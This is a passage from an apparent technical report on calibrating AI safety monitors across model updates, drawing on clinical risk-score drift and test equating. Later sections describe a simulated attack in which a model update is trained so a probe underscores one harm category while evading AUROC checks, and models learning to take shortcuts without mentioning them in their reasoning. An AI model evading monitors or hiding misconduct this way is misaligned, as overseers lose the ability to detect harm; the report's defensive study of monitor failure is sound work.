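The guarantee still holds with S-norm, as long as the normalization cohort is separate from the other images. S-norm treats both images in a pair alike, so a normalized score is another fixed way to compare two images, and the argument about ranks still applies. The guarantee does not cover methods that normalize only one side, such as Z-norm or T-norm alone. S-norm doesn't always help, and it reduced the share of correct matches in 26% of the combinations that Khazem tried. The guarantee also still depends on exchangeability. When the stored images showed some categories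 of products and the new ones showed others, the rate of false matches was between 0.33 and 2.48 times its target.

COVE compares two similar objects, so it does not fit AI monitoring, where the monitor scores one model's transcript. But the ordinary conformal rule works with any score that the operator fixes in advance. An operator could compute the mean and standard deviation of a model's scores on one set of harmless transcripts, use them to normalize the model's scores, and set the threshold on a second set. Khazem's warning about pairs also applies here. A thousand transcripts from each of ten models are plenty for setting those models' thresholds, but they amount to a sample of ten for predicting how an eleventh model will behave.

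### Alarms per step and alarms per task

Agents raise a further problem, because a monitor usually scores each step while reviewers deal with whole tasks. At a false-positive rate of 1% per step, a harmless task of 50 independent steps has about a 40% chance of a false alarm, and a task of ten steps has about a 10% chance. If one model takes 50 steps to do a job that another does in ten, its harmless tasks will be flagged about four times as often, even though a score means the same thing for both models at each step.

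Real steps are seldom independent, since they share a task and a context. Gao points out that without independence, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step could mean anything from 1% to 50% per 50-step task. The operator can find the actual rate per task only by measuring whole tasks.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) solves this by recording the highest score in each harmless task and setting the threshold on those maxima. A monitor raises an alarm during a task exactly when the task's highest score exceeds the threshold, so the guarantee covers the whole task, whatever its length. *ConfGuard* (2026), which monitors agents that plan machine maintenance, supports the approach. It met its false-alarm target when calibrated on complete trajectories but not when calibrated on separate time windows.

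Counting by task instead of by step leaves far fewer cases. A thousand steps from 20 tasks provide only 20 maximum scores, one per task, but ruling out a false-alarm rate of 5% takes 59. One of the two datasets in *ConfGuard* had only two trajectories, but the paper's guarantee needed 19.

A threshold set on maxima also gives the intended false-alarm rate only for one mix of task lengths. Suppose half of all harmless tasks have ten steps and half have 100, the steps are independent, and the overall rate is 1% per task. The rate is about 0.2% for short tasks and 1.8% for long ones. If a new model takes 100 steps on some of the tasks that used to take ten, the overall rate rises, and the operator has to measure the maxima again.

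Sadhuka and colleagues also propose a better score than the highest single-step score. After each step, they estimate how much more probable the scores so far would be in a failed task than in a successful one. If these likelihood ratios were exact, a threshold of 20 would limit false alarms to 5% of successful tasks without calibration. But the ratios are estimates, and when Schirmer and colleagues used this method on Mistral's solutions, the false-alarm rate exceeded targets of 5% and 10%. It stayed within both targets when they set the threshold using the highest ratio from each successful task. Both methods need examples of failure to estimate the ratios, so they lose the main advantage of using only harmless cases.

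### Good ranking and weak detection

Gao's probe that ranked cases well but caught no harmful ones was an extreme case. For other monitors, Gao chose thresholds that should keep the false-alarm rate within 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, then applied them once to new cases. The table shows monitors that combine an activation probe with text features.

| Task | AUROC | FPR and detection, 5% budget | FPR and detection, 10% budget |
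|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize high-stakes requests | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| Predict refusals | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| Predict that an agent will obey planted instructions | 0.799 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| Predict that a browser agent will fail | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had required at least 80% detection at both budgets, and no monitor achieved it. The 80% figure was a choice, but the gap between the first two AUROCs and the detection rates doesn't depend on it.

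The causes differ between rows. For high-stakes requests, Gao had only 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold, so few that a 5% budget allows only one threshold, the highest harmless score. The monitor used 0.7% of its 5% budget. Part of the weak detection in the first row therefore comes from the small sample, not the monitor. The refusal monitor had 372 harmless cases, so its misses at the 5% budget have more to do with real overlap between the scores.

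In the third row, the guarantee itself failed. The probe alone flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%) at the 10% budget. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.2%. Both sets came from the same benchmark, agent and kind of attack, but had different user tasks. An operator who calibrates on one set of tasks and deploys the agent on another should expect errors at least this large.

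Training a monitor to maximize AUROC can also reduce detection at the false-positive rate an operator chooses. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to do well only at false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. A similar attempt for a 5% limit made detection worse, so the approach is not dependable.

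### Equal false-alarm rates, unequal alarms

Like Z-norm, a false-alarm scale does not equalize detection rates or the chance that an alarm is real across models. The table shows the four example models at a calibrated threshold of 0.5 on Berlin's scale, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | FPR | TPR | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B | 0.1% | 28% | 22% |
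| Model C (higher base rate) | 0.1% | 28% | 74% |
| Model D (less accurate monitor) | 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The scale removes the whole difference between A and B. It can't show that the monitor barely detects harm on model D, because harmless cases don't show how harmful ones score. Berlin accepts this, noting that a detector that caught almost nothing would still calibrate to the same scale. Developers have to compare detection rates separately, which again requires harmful cases.

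Reviewers notice the share of alarms that are real more than the false-positive rate. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms were about safe sessions across four combinations of agent monitor and benchmark. The share of false alarms would be higher at the same false-positive rate where harm is rarer than in these benchmarks. Real and false alarms also had similar scores, so raising the threshold would have removed many of the real alarms along with the false ones.

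## Calibration drift in clinical risk models

An operator can check a false-alarm rate with harmless cases alone, but checking a probability of harm requires knowing the outcomes. Hospitals use the same risk score for years, often with a fixed threshold, while patients and treatments change, and they usually record who later fell ill or died. Researchers have used these records to measure calibration drift, the growing gap between the risks a score predicts and the outcomes that follow.

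The thresholds affect the care patients receive. In 2013, US cardiology guidelines recommended statins for people whose estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was above 7.5%. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that this threshold implies the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise develop the disease is about 12 times the harm of treating someone who would not. Emergency departments across Greater Manchester use a decision aid called T-MACS for patients with chest pain. It classes them as very low risk if their estimated probability of an acute coronary syndrome, such as a heart attack, is below 2%. According to Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021) in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, about 40% of patients fall below that threshold and can safely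 go home at once.

### Intercept and slope

The simplest check is calibration-in-the-large, which *Perioperative risk scores* defines as a comparison of the average predicted risk with the overall rate of the outcome. A fuller check fits a line to the log odds:

log odds of the outcome = a + b × predicted log odds

Perfectly calibrated predictions give a = 0 and b = 1. The calibration intercept is the best-fitting value of a when b is fixed at 1, and it is negative when predictions are too high on average. The calibration slope is b. A slope below 1 means predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate.

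| Predicted risk | True risk, intercept −0.69 and slope 1 | True risk, intercept 0 and slope 0.5 | True risk, intercept 0 and slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 12.5% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 25% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 75% | 98.8% |

These errors leave the AUROC unchanged but can change decisions. With an intercept of −0.69, the predicted odds are twice the true odds, and a person with a predicted risk of 7.5% has a true risk of 3.9%. Doctors who followed the statin guideline would treat many people whose true risk was well below the threshold.

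For a single yes-or-no decision, calibration matters only near the threshold. Mishra and colleagues prove this for net benefit, a measure that counts correct treatments and subtracts unnecessary ones, weighted by their harm. Among versions of a score that rank patients in the same order, only those calibrated at the threshold have the greatest net benefit. They therefore suggest giving patients near the threshold more weight when recalibrating, although this uses less of the data and makes the result noisier.

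### Scores that kept their ranking and lost their calibration

EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, is the best-known case of drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the score predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and only 2.8% died, so it predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their scores, while better care lowered their real risk. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

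A new version, EuroSCORE II, appeared in 2012. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 103,404 operations in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. The score ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89 in each three-month period, but deaths were 50% to 95% of the predicted number. Its performance changed little over the seven years, even though the share of planned operations fell from 75% to 54%. Because the score overestimated deaths in Dutch hospitals from the beginning, the error seems to come more from where it was used than from changes over time.

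A model's calibration can differ greatly between places. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that tested a COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, deaths were 0.65 times the predicted number, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group of patients ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital adopting it therefore could not have known whether the model would predict too many deaths or too few.

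*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) examines whether some kinds of model drift less than others. The researchers trained seven models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury during their stay, then tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven kept their ranking accuracy, with AUROCs of around 0.75, but all overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew steadily in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

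The main cause was a fall in the rate of kidney injury, from 7.7% to 6.2%. By itself, a fall of this size would produce an intercept of about −0.23, so a predicted risk of 10% would correspond to a true risk of 8.1%. The relationship between patients' characteristics and kidney injury also changed, which affected some types of model more than others. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis that also covers models of death within 30 days of admission, concludes that all of the models need checks, and that regression models need them more often than machine learning models.

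Drift can also be sudden. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, using a fixed threshold of 6. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

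Part of the increase came from cancelled operations, which left the hospitals with sicker patients. Even if none of the missing patients would have caused an alert, the share would have risen only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients or from higher scores for the same degree of illness. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so most of the alerts may have been right, but Michigan's nurses still had more than they could handle.

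### Level drift and structural drift

Drift is easier to repair when only the overall level of risk has changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues, 2026) calls this level drift. The calibration intercept moves away from 0 while the slope stays near 1. In structural drift, the slope moves away from 1 because the model no longer gives its predictors the right weights.

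They looked for both in 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in southern Poland between 2010 and 2020. They divided the admissions into five consecutive periods with equal numbers of patients, trained a model on the first period to predict death in intensive care, and tested it on the second. They repeated this three times, adding the next period to the training data each time and testing on the one after it.

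The AUROC on the unseen periods was 0.75 to 0.80, about the same as on the fitting data. The slopes were between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last period, the intercept was −0.204, and the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, but 40.5% did. Liberski and colleagues conclude that the model had level drift and that its weights still applied.

The weights changed more than the slope suggests. When patient characteristics were examined separately, 22 of 48 changed in how strongly they predicted death. High blood pressure, for example, was associated with a lower risk of death in the first period and a higher risk afterwards, probably because doctors recorded it in 37.5% of patients at first and 61.1% at the end. Some of the other changes occurred because the number of hospital units contributing data fell from 29 to 15. Even in a model that included the other characteristics, 15 of 37 changed.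 A slope summarizes all the weights in one number, so increases in some can offset decreases in others. A slope near 1 shows that the predictions are spread about right overall, but they may still be wrong for particular groups of patients.

A model can also have a very poor calibration slope at a new hospital without losing its ranking accuracy. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, trained a random forest to predict which thyroid cancers would stop responding to radioactive iodine. Its AUROC was 0.896 at the original hospital and 0.892 at a second, but its calibration slope at the second was 0.304, so its predictions there were far too extreme. The second hospital also had 0.61 times as many cases as the model predicted. These figures are uncertain because that hospital had 18 cases, while Van Calster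 and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200.

### Small corrections before large ones

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, arrange the possible repairs by how much of the model they change. If Z is the log odds predicted by the original model, the options are:

| Update | New log odds | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
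| None | Z | 0 |
| Intercept only | a + Z | 1 |
| Intercept and slope | a + b × Z | 2 |
| Full refit | a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … | One for each predictor, plus the intercept |

The methods in the second and third rows don't change how patients are ranked, and the third is the logistic calibration that speaker recognition engineers use. Only a full refit, which estimates a new weight (b₁, b₂, …) for each predictor (x₁, x₂, …), can improve the ranking. But it discards what the original data showed about the weights, so with few patients it may predict worse than the old model.

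The procedure for choosing between them starts by comparing a full refit with the original model on the new data, using a likelihood-ratio test.

1. If the full refit does not fit significantly better than the original model, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the full refit with the intercept-only update. If it is not significantly better, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare the full refit with the update of intercept and slope. If it is not significantly better, change only those two numbers. If it is, use the full refit.

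Testing each update separately against the original would raise the chance of changing a model that needed no change. This fixed order keeps that chance close to the chosen level, usually 5%. Vergouwe and colleagues tried it on three models.

| Outcome | Rate in old and new patients | Intercept | Slope | Selected update | AUROC, original and full refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing prostate cancer | 20%, 49% | 2.58 | 1.01 | Intercept only | 0.75, 0.75 |
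| Death after brain injury | 24%, 34% | −0.01 | 1.25 | Full refit | 0.84, 0.85 |
| Serious infection in children with fever | 13%, 11% | −0.18 | 0.96 | Full refit | 0.76, 0.77 |

The prostate model was developed on hospital patients, and the new data came from men who had taken part in screening. For these men, its predicted odds were about 13 times too low, but its weights were right on average. Refitting the whole model on the 278 new patients would have made its predictions too extreme for future patients, with an expected calibration slope of 0.86, or 0.76 using only the first 100 patients.

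In the brain injury data, the death rate was ten percentage points higher in the new patients, but the intercept needed no correction because these patients had worse injuries and the model had already predicted higher risks for them. A change in the base rate causes miscalibration only to the extent that the score doesn't already reflect it.

The last two rows also show a weakness of the procedure. With hundreds or thousands of patients, the improvement from a full refit can be statistically significant even when it raises the AUROC by only 0.01. Someone who has to test and approve every new model might reasonably prefer the smaller correction.

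Correcting the intercept can fix even a very large calibration error if the error has a simple cause. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, trained a model to predict dangerous aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease. Only 2.4% of the training cases had one, so the researchers resampled the data until 49% did. The resulting model predicted 18 times too many aneurysms. Changing the intercept made the predicted number match the observed one and left the slope at 0.94. The match was guaranteed because the researchers fitted and checked the correction on the same patients, but the slope suggests that the intercept was the main problem. Probabilities from AI monitors trained on balanced data need the same correction.

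Suppose an operator converts model A's scores to correct probabilities and applies the same conversion to the other three example AI models. Model C needs only a new intercept. Models B and D need new intercepts and new slopes, 0.83 for B and 0.4 for D.

### Deciding when to update

Many hospitals have updated their models only when somebody noticed a problem or found the money. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) contrasts EuroSCORE, whose second version came 13 years after the first, with QRISK, a British score for heart disease that its developers update every year. Even a newly fitted model can be out of date. If the rate of an outcome has risen steadily over five years, a model fitted to all five years of data will be calibrated to the middle of that period.

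A drift detector compares predictions with outcomes as the outcomes arrive. The simplest kind adds up the predicted risks of recent patients to get an expected number of deaths, and raises a warning if the actual number differs by more than chance would explain. A gap like the last one in the Polish data (44.4% against 40.5%) reaches two standard errors after about 650 admissions.

The detector also has to select the data for the update. Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues built one that continuously checks for a gap between predictions and outcomes, then selects data suitable for correcting the model. It was highly accurate in tests on simulated data, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020).

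*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a calibration drift detector for models of survival after admission with COVID-19 in New York. After every 500 patients, the detector checked calibration on the latest 2,000 and tried several kinds of update if the error passed a set limit. The updated models always did better than the originals, for all three model types tested.

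*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked better than other strategies and was least affected by how often the model was updated and how far back the data went. However, Jenkins and colleagues note that with frequent updates, a patient whose condition has not changed may get a different risk estimate from one day to the next only because the model has changed.

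Problems with a model's input data may be an earlier sign of trouble than outcomes. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, reports that calibration worsened earlier and more than the AUROC did. The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs, late data and other changes in how hospitals collected information than with changes in the patients. A hospital can watch for missing inputs without waiting to see who falls ill. An operator of an AI monitor could similarly watch for truncated transcripts or a changed prompt format.

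### When acting on a score changes the outcomes

When doctors use a risk score to treat patients effectively, its predictions become harder to check. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a complication, and doctors treat everybody above 15%. The treatment prevents half of the complications, so 100 patients have one instead of 200. Anyone who compares predictions with outcomes will conclude that the model predicts twice the true risk. If they lower its predictions to match, similar patients will get a predicted risk of 10%, doctors will stop treating them, and the complication rate will return to 20%. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this danger as "updating away useful signals".

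Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient does not get it and dies. When the hospital retrains the model on recent data, in which such patients almost never survive, the model predicts an even lower chance for the next one.

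The model in this example looks accurate throughout. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can keep its ranking accuracy after deployment while making patients worse off, and that a fall in ranking accuracy may be a sign of benefit. If treatment saves many of the patients with the highest scores, their outcomes become more like everyone else's, so ranking accuracy falls. The underlying difficulty, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, is that nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment.

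The same problem arises when an AI monitor's alarm blocks a reply or stops an agent. The operator can't observe whether harm would have followed, and has to rely on a reviewer's judgment of the transcript. If reviewers read only the cases that raised an alarm, they also never find the harmful cases the monitor missed, and a monitor retrained on their verdicts will keep missing them.

Reviewers could find the misses by reading a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm, but this would be slow. At model A's original threshold, with one harmful case in 1,000, they would have to read about 2,300 of these cases to find one miss.

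### How far the medical experience applies to AI monitors

The clinical studies support checking the calibration of AI monitors separately from their ranking. EuroSCORE and the kidney models kept their AUROCs for about a decade while their calibration steadily worsened. Frozen probes similarly kept their AUROCs after model updates while false alarms multiplied. The prostate example supports trying a small correction first, especially when new labelled cases are scarce.

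AI operators should time their checks differently from hospitals. A patient population usually changes gradually, so a hospital needs a detector to notice the change. An AI operator generally knows when a new model will replace the old one, and can start a new window of data at that point instead of sliding the existing window forward. The operator still needs regular checks for gradual changes between replacements, such as a shift in what users ask for. Davis and colleagues likewise recommend responding to periods of rapid drift as well as following a regular schedule.

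For a safety monitor, a new AI model may be more like a new scanner than an ageing population. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, sex and other characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and other details of how the hospital handled the case, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The network had relied on clues about which patients got which scan. A monitor could similarly rely on clues about which AI model it is monitoring if most of its harmful training examples came from one model, and recalibration would not fix this.

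The largest difference from clinical risk models is that hospitals record nearly every death, whereas most harm involving an AI model never receives a confirmed label. Suppose a monitor's probabilities average 0.1% and the true rate of harm is half that. Over 16,000 cases, the monitor would predict 16 harmful ones and about eight would occur, a difference of two standard errors. Noticing even this twofold error would require correct labels for all 16,000 cases. At the true rate, meeting the rule of thumb of 100 to 200 harmful cases would require 200,000 to 400,000 labelled cases.

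## Shared reference examples and the difference between a changed scale and a changed risk

Normalizing each model's scores on that model's own traffic hides the difference an operator most needs to see. A model that really behaves worse gets a higher baseline, so its bad behaviour is treated as normal. Operators may be tempted to use this method because labels are scarce in AI monitoring and it needs none.

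Suppose model E has the same score distributions as model A for both harmless and harmful cases, but 5% of its cases are harmful instead of 0.1%. At A's threshold of 2.326, E would raise about 3,800 alarms per 100,000 cases, more than three times as many as A, and three quarters of them would be real. If the operator instead flags the top 1% of each model's traffic, both models produce 1,000 alarms. The monitor then catches 56 of A's 100 harmful cases but only 964 of E's 5,000, and the operator can't tell from the alarm counts that E has a higher share of harmful cases.

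Real models can differ a lot in how often they do harm. Bakker and Louizos had six chat models answer the same 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and labeled the replies with the guard model Llama Guard 3. The share of unsafe replies ranged from 2.0% for Qwen2.5-3B to 12.2% for Mistral-7B. Normalizing each model's scores on all of its own replies would hide part of this sixfold difference.

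The same problem arises when a monitor normalizes scores within groups of similar inputs. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a safety detector that sorts inputs into clusters and scores each cluster on a different scale. One cluster contains 60,372 unsafe inputs and 510 safe ones. If an operator normalized scores using every input in that cluster, an input that resembled the harmful majority would count as normal. The paper instead rescales the scores using a small labelled sample.

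Normalizing only on harmless cases avoids most of this, but the operator has to decide which cases are harmless. Suppose a new agent reads private files it does not need during every routine task. If the operator counts these transcripts as harmless because the tasks were harmless, normalization subtracts the resulting rise in the agent's scores as if it were only a difference in style.

### Two explanations for the same scores

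E's unlabelled scores also fit a second explanation exactly. Harm may be as rare as on model A, and the monitor may rank cases just as well, but on a different scale. A score of 0 on A would become 0.06 on E, 2.35 would become 3.37, and every other score would move to the value at the same percentile in E's traffic. Such a map exists between any two distributions of continuous scores.

| Per 100,000 cases from model E | More harm, same scale | Same harm, changed scale |
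|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 5,000 | 100 |
| Cases that score 3.37 or higher | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful cases among those | 964 | 56 |

Under the first explanation, 96% of the highest-scoring cases are harmful and the operator should investigate the model. Under the second, 6% are harmful and the operator should raise the old threshold. A method that uses only unlabelled scores receives the same input under both explanations, so it gives the same answer, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

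According to Shire and Kim, *Rankings survive, scales drift*, an anonymous paper from October 2026, shows that any correction based only on unlabelled scores must leave a probe miscalibrated after some model updates. The paper studied probes that predict when a model that reads images and text will make a mistake. Further training mostly shifted the probes' scores by a common amount, which preserved the ranking but made the probabilities inaccurate. Re-centring the scores on unlabelled inputs can undo such a shift, but the operator has to know that nothing else changed.

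Ratings by people have the same ambiguity. In *Arbitrary Miscalibrations in Ratings*, Wang and Shah describe one reviewer who gives a paper 0.5 and another who gives a different paper 0.8. If both report their true opinions, the second paper is better. If the first reviewer halves every score, the first paper's true score was 1, and it is better. Wang and Shah prove that when reviewers may distort their scores in arbitrary ways, no deterministic rule for choosing the better paper always beats random guessing.

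Extra assumptions can help the operator tell a changed scale from a changed risk. The change of scale in the example stretches the highest scores much more than the rest, whereas the updates that Shire and Kim measured mostly shifted and stretched all harmless scores evenly. If the operator assumes that the scale can only shift and stretch evenly, the long upper tail of E's scores becomes evidence of more harm.

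*CyberCane* (2026) tested an assumption of this kind on detectors of phishing emails. The method assumes that unlabelled scores form two bell-shaped groups, treats the lower group as legitimate mail, and sets the threshold so that 1% of that group exceeds it. Even when the researchers supplied the true share of phishing, which no operator would know, the false-positive rate was between 5.5% and 8.5%. The paper concludes that the method is worth using when an organization has no labels, but the method cannot guarantee a 1% rate.

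Labels can also be used on a correction that doesn't help. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe that estimates whether a model watching a video has enough evidence to answer a question. On a new benchmark, the probe was right 14% of the time at the old threshold and 87% at one chosen on the new data. Correcting the probe took labels, and it helped only where the share of positive cases had changed. Where that share had stayed the same, using the same number of labels made accuracy slightly worse. A user therefore couldn't tell whether the correction would help without knowing the share of positive cases in the new data, which was uncertain.

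### Easier tests and abler candidates

Examination boards face the same ambiguity. Suppose one group of candidates averages 60 points on form X of a test in spring, and another group averages 66 on form Y in autumn. Either form Y is easier or the autumn candidates are better, and the board can't tell which from the two averages.

Test equating solves this by including some of the same questions, called anchor questions, in both forms. Suppose the spring group averages 12.0 correct answers on 20 anchor questions and the autumn group averages 12.9, with a standard deviation of 3 in both groups. The autumn group is then 0.3 standard deviations stronger. If total scores have a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, the difference in ability accounts for 3 of the 6 points, and the easier form accounts for the other 3.

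Linear linking turns this reasoning into a conversion rule. It converts a score x on form X to an anchor score v using the spring group, then converts v to a score y on form Y using the autumn group:

v = 12.0 + (3 / 10) × (x − 60)

y = 66 + (10 / 3) × (v − 12.9)

A score of 60 on form X corresponds to 12.0 on the anchor questions and 63 on form Y, so a candidate who scored 63 in autumn did as well as one who scored 60 in spring.

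Equipercentile linking replaces each straight line with a comparison of percentiles. It matches a form X score to the anchor score exceeded by the same share of the spring group, then matches that anchor score to the form Y score exceeded by the same share of the autumn group. This method can follow a curved relationship between the forms, but it needs many candidates to be accurate at very high and very low scores.

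Without anchor questions, equipercentile linking is correct only if the two groups are equally able. The second explanation of model E's scores is an equipercentile link without anchors. It matches the two models' traffic percentile by percentile, so it is correct only if both models do equal amounts of harm. Quantile transfer, the repair of frozen probes that relies on live traffic, makes the same assumption at a single threshold.

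Anchor questions can also fail. Suppose one of the 20 questions leaks before autumn, so everybody gets it right instead of half the group. The autumn average on the anchor questions rises to 13.4, and a spring score of 60 now converts to 61.3 instead of 63. Every autumn candidate gains 1.7 unearned points. Examiners can catch this by comparing results question by question. The autumn group should do about 4.5 percentage points better on a typical anchor question, so a 50-point rise stands out. The examiners can then drop that question and recalculate the link.

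Reference prompts can leak into a monitored model's training data. One public dataset that Shire and Kim used to fine-tune Mistral-7B happened to contain 7.9% of their harmless evaluation prompts. After they removed the matching prompts from the evaluation, the damage they had measured for that dataset persisted, but their label-free check correctly cleared only 78% of undamaged cases from the safety-trained models, down from 99%. They could not explain the drop. Operators should therefore keep reference prompts private and replace some regularly.

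### Fixed text or the model's own replies

Harmless reference prompts serve as anchor questions in AI monitoring. For model E, the operator could run 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the model and score them with an activation probe. About 10 will reach 2.326 if the scale is unchanged, as on model A, but about 37 will if the scale has changed as in the second explanation. Chance alone would hardly ever produce so large a difference.

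Once the operator knows the false-positive rate (FPR) and the true-positive rate (TPR), the alarms in ordinary traffic give an estimate of how common harm is:

base rate = (share of traffic flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model E with an unchanged scale, the estimated base rate is (3.8% − 1%) / (57% − 1%), or 5%. If the monitor caught only 30% of E's harmful cases, the same alarm rate would imply a base rate of almost 10%, so labelled harmful cases are needed to measure what share the monitor catches. The estimate also assumes that E's ordinary harmless traffic resembles the reference prompts. If E's users have started asking more harmless questions about computer security, false alarms may rise and be mistaken for harm.

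The reference set can be fixed text that every model reads, or shared prompts that every model answers. Fixed text suits activation probes. Each model turns the same text into different activations, but a text that is harmless for one model is harmless for all of them, so a difference in scores shows a difference in scale. However, a model's activations may differ between text it has just written and text from another source, so fixed text could give the wrong correction for a probe that scores replies in deployment.

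A guard model gives a fixed text the same score whichever monitored model receives it, so scoring fixed texts can reveal changes in the guard but not differences between monitored models. Examination boards use a similar check on people who grade written answers. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) explain in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that graders often rescore a set of old answers on a later occasion to check whether grading has become stricter or more lenient. The board may choose equal numbers of answers from each score level or keep the original proportions. Equal numbers would be better for an operator replacing a guard, because harmful cases are rare in ordinary traffic and the original proportions would leave too few high scores to compare.

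To find out whether one model's style raises a guard's scores, the operator has to collect each model's own replies and have someone label them for harm. The labels are needed because the replies can differ in harm as well as in style, as the replies to the BeaverTails prompts did. Another guard could label them with less effort, but it may be biased by style too, and agreement between the two guards would not rule this out.

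The choice of prompts can favour one model over another. In the comparison where Mistral had the most unsafe replies, Bakker and Louizos chose the prompts using trial replies from Qwen3-4B. For another experiment, they kept every BeaverTails prompt to which Llama-3.1-8B had given an unsafe trial reply, then added prompts to which its replies had been safe. On this second set, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share of unsafe replies among the six models, 29.8%, while Qwen3-4B had 3.2%. Llama-3.1-8B's share on the first set was only 3.6%. The replies in the second experiment were also much shorter, so the choice of prompts is not the only possible cause. Still, a reference set built from one model's failures will tend to make that model look worse. Collecting failures from every model would be fairer.

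### What only harmful reference cases can show

A few harmful cases in a supposedly harmless reference set recreate the original problem on a small scale. Shire and Kim tested this by adding the highest-scoring harmful prompts to the 1,000 stored prompts they used to choose a new threshold after an update. When the added prompts made up 1% of the set, the new threshold flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. The threshold was meant to flag 1% of the 1,000 prompts, so it depended on the top ten scores, which here came from harmful prompts.

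Even a clean set of harmless cases can miss a serious failure. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls a model update and trains the new version so that the probe gives lower scores to one category of harmful prompts. For one of the three categories they tried, the attack worked in three of five attempts without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. Harmless prompts scored about the same as before, and the overall ranking barely changed because the attack affected only one kind of harm.

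In a canary check, the operator stores labelled harmful prompts from every category and scores them again after each update. The check flagged all eight cases in which a full-strength attack had substantially reduced detection of the targeted category. But it gave only a rough estimate of how much detection had fallen, and it can protect only the categories that the stored prompts cover. Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the attack, and they did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

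Stored harmful prompts work for a probe that reads prompts, but they can't show that a model has learned to describe its own misconduct differently. If developers penalize a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model may learn to take the same shortcuts without mentioning them.

If an updated model stops announcing its shortcuts, a monitor that looks for them in written reasoning will raise fewer alarms, and an operator might conclude that the model has improved. Rescoring fixed texts would not correct that impression, because the monitor would still give old transcripts their old scores, including transcripts in which a model announced its shortcuts. More useful reference cases are tasks where a program can check what the model did, such as whether it solved a programming problem or only wrote code to fool the tests. The operator can then compare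 the monitor's scores for confirmed shortcuts before and after the update. If those scores have fallen, the monitor has become less sensitive, and a drop in alarms is not good evidence of a safer model.

### Describing activations by their distance from shared examples

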